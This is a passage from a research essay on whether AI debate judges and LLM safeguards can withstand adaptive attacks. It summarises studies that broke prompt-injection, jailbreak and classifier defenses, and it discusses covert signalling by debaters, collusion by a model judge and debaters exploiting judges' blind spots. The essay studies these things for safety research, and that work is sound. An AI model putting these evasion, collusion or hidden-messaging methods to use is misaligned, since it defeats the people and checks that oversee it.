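| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to derail its own harmful answers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | every case tested |
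| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same, with agents in mind | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Flag suspicious text with a separate model | 90–94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Does the same | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

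Nasr and colleagues warn that these numbers are not comparable across defenses. They followed each original paper's way of testing, so the tasks and attacks differ. For example, PIGuard's 71 percent and Circuit Breakers' 100 percent measure different things.

The most striking change was in the two prompting defenses against injection. The fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for agents, succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. But the 1 percent comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist injection. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting did almost nothing even against the fixed attacks, which succeeded 28 percent of the time with it and 30 percent without it.

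OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better. The fixed attacks never worked on it, even without a defense, but the search attack succeeded 75 percent of the time. Spotlighting lowered this to 47 percent, so it may have helped this model. Nasr and colleagues believe that an attacker with a larger budget would succeed often against GPT-5 Mini too.

The training defenses failed for a reason already seen in defenses for image models. Their developers trained the models on attacks prepared in advance, so the models learned to resist those attacks but not later ones.

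The filters struggled to detect injections because a good one can look like an ordinary office note about company policy. A filter strict enough to catch it will also block a lot of harmless text. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 percent of its normal tasks with it, down from 74 percent without it.

MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise the material, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. An action that doesn't depend on the user's request probably comes from an instruction hidden in the material. Even when the attacker didn't know MELON was there, the search attack got past it 76 percent of the time by finding texts that happened to work only in the first run. Once the attacker knew the design, it wrote instructions that applied only in the first run, and success rose to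 95 percent.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defenses because the attack they used was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. In these systems, the agent plans all its actions before it reads anything untrusted, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. This protection is strong, but it works only for tasks that an agent can plan without reading untrusted text. A debate judge can't use it because its decision has to depend on what the debaters say.

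### More broken defenses

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed eight defenses for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their attacker had full access to the internals of both the agent and the defense. They tested two small models on 100 cases, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense.

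One of the two agents followed the hidden instructions in 56 percent of cases when it had no defense. Training it on examples of attacks cut this to 12 percent, and the adaptive attack raised it back above 50 percent. The other agent had seemed safe because it followed the instructions in only 9 percent of cases without any defense, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than half the time as well. A filter that had flagged 61 percent of the original attacks caught 1 percent of the adapted ones on the first agent and 10 percent on the second.

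One of the eight defenses has a model paraphrase incoming text, which should scramble any optimised string. Zhan and colleagues optimised a second string that made the paraphraser reproduce the first. Their results show that the original attacks had revealed little about the defenses' weaknesses, though the exact percentages may not carry over to a commercial system because the models were small and the attacker was very well informed.

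*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examined a defense that measures a "toxic" signal and a "jailbreak" signal in a model's internal activity. JBShield flags a prompt only if both signals are above a threshold. Its designers reported 0 percent success for attacks that tried to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. That was an odd choice of attack, because an attacker needs to get only one signal below its threshold to avoid detection, and strengthening the other helps the detector, if anything.

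Derya and Sunar suppressed the toxic signal and the model's tendency to refuse, and left the jailbreak signal alone. Their attack had an average success rate of 46.2 percent across five configurations, with a high of 53.4 percent. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples did not fix the problem.

They also propose a replacement, which checks the model's tendency to refuse at several layers. Their best attack on it succeeded only 7 percent of the time and needed 13 times the computation. This result is encouraging, but it comes from an adaptive test by the defense's own designers, as did JBShield's 0 percent.

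### Why people often beat the algorithms

Nobody would try to fool an image classifier by hand, because a person can't see which pixels matter and a simple program can easily compute which ones do. Nasr and colleagues note that such programs broke image defenses far more reliably than any human could.

Text differs from images because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a word can't be changed by a very small amount. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to swap a word for a different one, which may change the model's behaviour in a way the gradient did not predict. The best-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string about 20 word-pieces long. People already know a lot about how to persuade with words. They can invent a pretext or claim some authority, and when one story fails,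 they can often guess why and tell a better one.

Nasr and colleagues compared their human participants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of them. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search attack ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

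Debate judges also read text, so a skilled human arguer may still easily fool a judge that has withstood only automated attacks. But the human advantage may not last, because the search and reinforcement-learning attacks both use language models to write their attempts, and those models keep getting better at writing.

### When the grader is wrong

Measuring an attack's success rate requires deciding whether each attempt worked. For prompt injection this is fairly easy, since a program can check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an e-mail. For jailbreaks, someone has to judge whether the answer is really harmful. Human readers are expensive, so researchers usually give the job to another language model, called the grader.

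Nasr and colleagues had trouble with automatic scoring themselves. In one test, their reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which proved nothing about the defense. They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited the scoring.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four published graders with human judgments of answers produced by attacks. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models, and collected 6,642 human labels of the answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. Earlier validation studies had found high agreement between graders and people, but on more ordinary answers than the strange ones that attacks produce.

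The coin-flip result applies to hard cases. People labelled just the answers that a fifth grading system had flagged as harmful, because most of the rest were obvious refusals. They agreed that the answer was harmful in only 22 percent of these cases. The study therefore doesn't measure how accurate graders are across all answers, or how many harmful answers the fifth system missed. Errors on flagged answers still matter a great deal, because those are the answers researchers report as successful attacks.

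Attacks that make many attempts gain the most from a faulty grader. Suppose an attack makes 10,000 attempts, the model never gives a harmful answer, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. The tester will see about ten "successes" and report that the attack worked. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the grader's false alarms.

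Combining several graders didn't help much. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, and when three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too. A panel of model judges in a debate could share blind spots in the same way.

These statistics have another weakness besides the graders. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), points out that an attack can have a high success rate and still work inconsistently when someone runs it again.

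Where jailbreak results rest on a grader alone, false alarms may have made some defenses look weaker than they were. The results against agent defenses don't have this problem, because Zhan and colleagues counted whether the agent took the harmful action, and so did Nasr and colleagues in their AgentDojo tests.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Defenders can reasonably reply that real attackers have limited time, skill and money, so a defense that experts can break may still stop nearly everyone else. On this view, Nasr and colleagues set the wrong standard by giving the attacker a large budget and testing only whether the defense would break. They concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

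The best public evidence for this reply comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and block it if it breaks a written set of rules, for example about biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the forbidden questions in an area. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a first prototype withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but also refused many harmless requests.

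In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later versions. They paid people to look for a single method that would extract answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
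|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

The previous system checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could get the model to answer in code words that looked harmless without the question. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its question. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, and it refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

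An attacker who gets past the classifiers may also end up with a much less competent assistant. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had worked on the previous-generation system. The attacks cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent.

This is real progress, though the last row of the table is weaker evidence of it than it looks. If the production version were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Assuming the attempts are independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The improvement across all four versions is stronger evidence.

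Tests of the two-stage version show that one group of testers can miss flaws that another group finds. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for it, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best figures on how much effort experts need to jailbreak a model. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also reported that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the times as roughly 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

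Needing seven hours of an expert's time would deter a casual troublemaker but not a determined group. The protection is also uneven. Davies reports that other kinds of harmful content still took only about 10 minutes to obtain. He found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes the gains to engineering work. If the same holds for debate, developers can't count on a smarter judge being harder to fool.

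Two months later, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) described an automated attack that needs no information except whether the classifier blocked each message. The attack found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Human red-teamers had fully succeeded against those classifiers only once in more than 3,700 hours. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. With some basic extra prompting, the answers to harmful questions scored 68 percent on average for technical detail, up from zero without the attack. A similar search beat the filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210.

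The $330 covered only the cost of running the attack. AISI had spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The companies had also agreed not to ban AISI's accounts, whereas an ordinary user who sent hundreds of thousands of blocked messages would probably be banned. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and both companies have since added protections against this attack.

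The defenders are right that it matters how much effort an attack takes, but a defense that takes one kind of attacker a lot of effort to break can take another kind far less. AISI's search used 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as the entire human test of the production classifiers.

In its more recent claims, Anthropic is still reporting failed searches for universal jailbreaks. In June 2026, Quartz (2026) quoted the company as saying that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models before launch without finding one. Days later, a government order led Anthropic to shut both models down. When access returned, SecurityBrief reported that Anthropic said the order had rested on a narrow finding and that there was still no known universal jailbreak. The company also conceded that no developer was likely to achieve perfect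 resistance.

The argument from cost is much weaker for debate training. A would-be weapon maker has to pay for queries, risks losing the account and may give up. In debate training, the developer supplies the queries by running the judge on every debate, and the debater isn't banned for failed attempts to fool the judge. A large training run could easily involve more than 660,000 verdicts.

Making a judge hard to fool could still help if honest arguments are easier to find than tricks, because training might then converge on honest arguments first. This depends on how hard it is to win dishonestly compared with honestly. Hours spent red-teaming don't measure this comparison, because a red-teamer has no honest way to win.

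## What does debate theory require of the judge, and can a passed test show it?

Debate theory requires a judge who answers small, simple questions correctly, or gets only a limited share of them wrong. Theorists have proved that with such a judge, and under certain rules, an honest debater can beat every dishonest one. A passed test can't show that a real judge is good enough, because it covers only the questions and debaters the testers tried.

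### The judge in the proofs

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program, $H$, that reads the debate and accepts or rejects Alice's claim. If Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, Alice can be sure of winning on question $q$ when

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that she has a statement $H$ will accept whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more moves in the same alternating pattern. Irving and colleagues proved that such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take an astronomically long time.

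One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says 26. She has to split her total, so she says 15 are below 50 and 11 are between 50 and 99. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about seven rounds they are down to a single number, 91, which Alice says is prime. So far the judge has only had to add. The judge now checks 91, finds it is 7 × 13, and Bob wins.

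But 91 looks prime, and a judge who believes it is prime will give Alice the win. This can't happen in the theorem, where the judge is a program that the designer may choose to suit the problem and that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say only experiments can show whether people judge well enough. If people don't, it matters how debate fails: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

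The 2018 theorem also gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs not much more computation than it takes to solve the problem, while the liar can use as much as it likes. They treat human judgement as an oracle $O$, a black box that answers any question it receives. Let $A$ and $B$ be the honest strategies for Alice and Bob, let $A'$ and $B'$ be any strategies at all, and let $V^O$ equal 1 when Alice wins. A protocol works if

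$$\Pr[V^{O}(A,B')=1] \ge c \ \text{ for every } B' \text{ when Alice's claim is right,}$$

$$\Pr[V^{O}(A',B)=1] \le s \ \text{ for every } A' \text{ when it is wrong,}$$

with $c$ above one half and $s$ below it. In their main result for human judges, $c$ is 3/5 and $s$ is 2/5.

This guarantee covers every opposing strategy, which no test could do, but it takes the judge's answers as given. The "right" answer is whatever a long computation would produce if it consulted the human at each step. If the human believes that 91 is prime, the "right" count of primes below 100 is 26, and a debater who gives the true count of 25 loses.

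People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. They require that small errors in these probabilities have only a small effect on the final result. For example, if one person in a survey switches their answer, the share who say yes barely changes, but the number of yeses switches between odd and even. Formally, if no probability is off by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final result must be off by less than $K\delta$, for some constant $K$.

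This condition covers small errors on many questions, but not a complete error on one. For a judge who is always wrong about 91, $\delta$ is 1, and if $K$ is 1 or more, the condition gives no guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debate can work with an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly.

Later work has reduced how much the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that a judge can check a computation of about a million elementary steps by reading 23 bits. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob uses 20 bits to name the one he disputes. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, for the disputed result and its two inputs. The verdict then depends on checking that one step correctly.

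*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) improves on an earlier protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has a 26 percent chance of picking one of those at random, and the debate can run many times. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is that fragile.

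The earlier protocol guaranteed honesty only on average across questions, while the new one guarantees it on each question. This guarantee covers worst-case questions and debaters, but not a worst-case judge, because when the debate comes down to a single paper, the protocol counts the paper as supporting the claim if the human says it does.

Even when the judge always reaches the right verdict, a debater may be able to pass hidden information, which a test that only counts correct verdicts would miss. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the 2024 protocol, in which Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. Alice can nudge each number up or down without risking the debate, and the pattern of nudges can carry information about a question the judge never asked. The amount of information can grow in proportion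 to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest that Bob look for small discrepancies that persist from round to round, which limits this strategy but doesn't guarantee that nothing gets through.

### Where the safety case depends on the judge

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which UK AISI also published as a post, applies this theory to an AI agent that does research in a sealed-off data centre. It has four main claims:

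1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as anyone could.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. A system that is wrong so rarely can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Claim 2 depends partly on the judge. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each line. That process is impractical to run, but debate is supposed to give nearly the same answers. Those answers will be mostly true only if the judge's systematic errors are limited. Since a model would stand in for the human judges, the humans' judgments must be accurate enough and the model must match them closely enough.

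Trial debates would provide the evidence about people. Buhl and colleagues doubt that results from mathematics will carry over, and they point out that testers can look for known biases but may miss undiscovered ones. Their main worry about the model is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

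A bad judge would weaken the other three claims too. As UK AISI acknowledges, training the debaters more thoroughly doesn't necessarily help if the reward is wrong. Continued training would use the same judge, so it would keep rewarding the same mistakes. The limit on harm depends partly on a final check, in which the agent's research paper has to pass several debates in a row. If each debate had an independent 10 percent chance of missing a false paper, five debates would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if the paper exploits a blind spot of the judge, all five could miss it every time.

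### What a failed attack shows

Let $e(q,a)$ be the chance of a wrong verdict on question $q$ when the dishonest debater uses strategy $a$. Worst-case error takes the most damaging permitted strategy for each question and averages over questions. If $A$ is the set of permitted strategies and $T$ is the set that testers have tried, then $T$ is only part of $A$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{a\in T} e(q,a)\Big] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_{a\in A} e(q,a)\Big].$$

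A test estimates the left side, which is a lower bound on the worst-case error on the right. The developer needs an upper bound to know that the worst-case error is small.

For example, suppose one test debater fools the judge on 10 percent of questions and another does so on a different 10 percent. The worst-case error is at least 20 percent. If the testers add 50 more debaters and none fools the judge, the lower bound is still 20 percent, and the true worst-case error could be 20 percent or 90 percent.

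A successful attack therefore refutes a claim that the judge is robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim. A failed attack is more reassuring when the attacker is better. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the judge has a serious weakness. If the attacker would find such a weakness 80 percent of the time, a failed attack should lower the developer's estimate to 17 percent. If the attacker would find it only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47 percent. Nobody knows how often future debaters would find such a weakness.

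An upper bound requires an argument that also covers the strategies nobody tried. Randomized smoothing provides such an argument for small changes to an image. The debate proofs also cover every debater strategy, but they assume that the judge's answers are right, so they can't be evidence that the answers are right.

### Three hundred questions without a mistake

Suppose a judge answers 300 randomly chosen questions and gets them all right. If the judge's true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the average error rate is below about 1 percent. In general, $n$ questions without a mistake give an upper bound of about $3/n$, so lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 questions without a mistake.

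An error rate of 1 percent might be fine for a judge who hears one ordinary argument per question, but a debater in training can try many arguments. If each of $k$ arguments has an independent 1 percent chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-0.99^{k}.$$

For 100 arguments this is 63 percent, and for 500 it is 99 percent.

To keep the chance that at least one of 100 arguments succeeds below 5 percent, each argument's chance of success would have to be about 0.05 percent. To establish that, a tester would need the judge to answer about 5,800 questions without a mistake. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of arguments, so a million arguments would require about 58 million questions.

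The assumption that attempts are independent may be far from true. At one extreme, every argument might fool the judge on 1 percent of questions and none might on the rest. The chance of fooling the judge on a randomly chosen question would then be 1 percent, even after 100 arguments.

But a debater that learns could do much better than the formula suggests, because its attempts aren't independent. It can improve an argument that nearly worked, as the attacker that broke the Data Sentinel defense did, and a trick that wins on one question may win on hundreds of others.

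The calculation also assumes that the debater can find out which argument works. In a single debate with no practice, it would have to guess, and its chance would still be 1 percent. During training, it learns from the verdicts which arguments win.

The opponent is also missing. If Bob exposes nine out of ten arguments that would otherwise have fooled the judge, again independently, each argument's chance of success falls to 0.1 percent.

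| Arguments tried | Chance that at least one works, without Bob | With Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Bob helps a lot in this example, though less as the number of arguments grows. He may also fail on the same kind of argument every time, for instance because he can see the flaw but can't explain it to this judge. Training would then push Alice towards making that kind of argument.

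### Letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers

If testing can't show that a judge is always right, one option is to design a debate that needs less from the judge. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, tried this in May 2025 in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

Irving starts from the usual assumption that some very expensive computation would give a safe answer if it could consult people as often as it liked. For this to be true, the computation has to cope with people's systematic mistakes, which he considers a lot to ask. He replaces it with the more modest assumption that the human is wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, although nobody knows which ones:

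$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\text{the human is wrong about } x\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution, which specifies how often each question comes up.

He then lets Bob choose a rule that marks certain questions. Whenever the debate would use the human's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes. The marked questions can make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions, measured by $\mu$.

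In the prime-counting debate, suppose the questions ask equally often about each number from 0 to 99, and the human's only mistake is to think that 91 is prime. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, Bob can overwrite one answer. When Alice says there are 26 primes, he overwrites the answer about 91 and wins. In general, if a false claim depends on the human's mistakes, Bob can use his overwrites to correct them. This requires Bob, but not the developer, to know where the mistakes are.

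The drawback is that Bob can also overwrite correct answers. Alice can no longer defend any exact total, because Bob can always make it wrong by changing one answer. She can still defend the claim that there are more than 20 primes below 100, since one answer changes the total by only one. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in any $\varepsilon$ share of the questions. This condition resembles the rule against fragile arguments that Li and colleagues introduced later.

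Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters. One problem is that a rule covering every possible question would be too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. The developer can check that Cliff doesn't mark too many questions by testing a random sample. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

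### Which questions does the judge get?

The protocol requires choosing a distribution $\mu$, and Irving points out two very different candidates: the natural distribution of questions and the one that trained debaters induce.

The prime-counting judge is wrong about one number in 100, so if every number comes up equally often, its error rate is 1 percent. But Alice chooses where to put the extra prime she invents. Once she learns that the judge thinks 91 is prime, she will put it there every time. Bob's challenges will then lead to 91, and the judge will be wrong in every debate in which Alice lies.

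More generally, if trained debaters make each question come up at most $r$ times as often as it naturally would, the judge's error rate is at most $r\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent and $r$ is 10, the rate could reach 10 percent. In the prime example, 91 goes from one question in 100 to all of them, so $r$ is 100 and the bound is useless.

In a small experiment in the 2018 proposal, debaters changed the kind of mistake a judge made. The judge was a model trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole digit, and one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, up to six in total, and a search program chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations.

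The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw random pixels, and its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits. Debate raised its accuracy to 88.9 percent, but most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

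The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge chose among ten digits in one case and between two in the other. Still, debate seems to have helped this judge a lot. The experiment also suggests that a test with random pixels would have given a poor idea of which lies would work.

A developer can record the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, so the induced distribution is easier to determine than the natural one. Testing the judge on 300 of those questions would be much better than testing it on 300 ordinary ones, but the tester would need to know the right answers. The result would also apply only to the debaters as they were when recorded, since further training could lead them to different questions.

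### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose $\varepsilon$. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known right answers to compare with the human's. Anyone can check a judge's claim that 91 is prime by dividing 91 by 7, but nobody can do the equivalent for a judgement about whether a research plan is safe.

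Wei Dai also worried that Alice could not win on many questions. A debate over whether 89 is prime depends on only one of the judge's answers, so Bob can overwrite it and beat an honest Alice. Wei Dai's own example used an oracle that reports whether any computer program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob could overwrite them all.

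Irving's reply suggested two ways to choose $\varepsilon$. The first was to compare ordinary human answers with more careful ones, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time. This would give some idea of $\varepsilon$, at least where extra effort makes answers more accurate and someone knows the distribution $\mu$. The second, which he said "isn't amazing," was for developers to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system could no longer make progress on the work they wanted, then lower it a little.

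Comparing quick answers with careful ones is useful, but it can't reveal mistakes that both share. More effort can even make a mistake worse. Recchia and colleagues report in *Confirmation Bias* that people who researched a question online became more confident in an AI system's answer, even when it was wrong. Setting $\varepsilon$ to the largest error rate that the system can tolerate and still be useful doesn't measure the human's errors, so the human's real error rate might be higher.

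Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study that had seemed to show that a simple method of oversight helped. Participants had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. That can produce good scores when the AI is usually right, but it isn't meaningful oversight once the AI knows far more than the person. A debate judge might pass a test in the same way.

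Another commenter on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes the mistakes in a particular direction. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* makes the related point that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. If so, $\varepsilon$ depends on the debater as well as the question, and a developer who measured it with weak debaters could underestimate it.

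### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe how this could happen when AI systems do safety research. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. If the reward is reviewers' approval, training discourages the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

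Suppose reviewers catch 90 of the 100 mistakes in an AI's early research papers. Training then removes those 90 kinds of mistake and leaves the other ten. The reviewers are as competent as before, but they catch none of the mistakes in new papers. Someone who had tested them on the early papers would have expected them to catch 90 percent.

Debate might help by breaking a difficult judgement into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the smaller questions will still be hard. For example, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether a later model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts could disagree about this, but existing debate protocols rely on one person being able to answer each small question clearly and correctly.

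The answers may also share a hidden assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, a judge who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even after assessing each paper correctly individually.

To test judges on such tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that an expert can check but a non-expert can't, or finished research projects whose results the AI has never seen. Testers could then compare the judge's answers with the right ones to estimate $\varepsilon$ for non-experts. They would still have no estimate for questions that no expert can answer, which is where developers most need debate.

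## How strong were the persuaders that human judges have faced in experiments?

Human judges in debates have mostly faced weak persuaders. The two debate experiments described here, both from October 2026, used language models that followed written instructions and were not trained to persuade a judge. Other researchers have tested trained persuaders on people, but those persuaders learned on stand-ins for people and faced no opponent.

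### Debaters with nothing but instructions

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technical topics that few non-experts know well. On the topic of supersonic aircraft, for example, one debater might correctly argue that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for them, while the other argued that the policy only supported exploratory research. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three statements of up to 100 words.

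Judges picked an answer before reading the debate and again afterward, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other judges took part in consultancy, a comparison condition in which they could question a single AI that argued for one answer. That answer was wrong half the time. These judges' accuracy did not really change (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after), but they became more confident.

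The opponent therefore seems to have helped, though probably by less than 16 points. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, and the debate group started well below that, so some of its gain may just be a return to chance. In another condition, judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, a final score similar to the debate group's, but the gain was not statistically significant.

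These debaters had little chance to exploit their judges. Carro and colleagues asked the judges beforehand what they believed, and about half had the wrong general idea of the topic, but the debaters didn't know which ones. A debater that knew its judge thought supersonic airliners had never flown could have built its whole case on that belief. The debaters also never learned who won, so this was a static attack. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average-case robustness, because each debater had to defend an assigned statement and couldn't look for a falsehood that people would find easier to believe.

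The judges' confidence partly predicted whether they were right. After the debate, 61 percent of all answers were right, compared with 74 percent among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could discard the low-confidence verdicts, but training on the rest would reward a debater for leading judges into confident mistakes.

### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Carro and colleagues also tested juries, which Voudouris and colleagues had proposed on theoretical grounds as a protection against judge hacking. For the voting tests, they grouped the individual verdicts they already had and counted the votes. A majority vote was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one judge with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with 40 each, raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

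Judges who talked the case over in small groups were right 63.0 percent of the time after the debate and 62.2 percent after the discussion, so the discussion did not improve their accuracy. These were the best final scores for human judges under any method in the study, though the groups again started below 50 percent. When people instead discussed the case with two language models, their accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

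Juries of language models gained less from debate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to start from a true or a false general belief, raised their majority-vote accuracy from 50.5 to 53.8 percent, which was not a significant gain. Seven copies did no better than three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, the discussion lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

The copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right. In juries of three that didn't have to reach a consensus, a copy in the minority changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for copies in the majority. Discussion did raise the accuracy of juries of seven drawn from several models, from 58 to 64 percent. But the researchers also gave those judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the mix of models may not be the reason for the improvement.

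A jury, like repeated debates before one judge, protects less when the mistakes are shared. If an argument has a 30 percent chance of fooling each of three jurors, it fools a majority about 22 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 30 percent of the time when they are always fooled together. The debaters in this study weren't looking for misconceptions that jurors share, though a trained debater would have every reason to.

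### Tricks that had already worked on models

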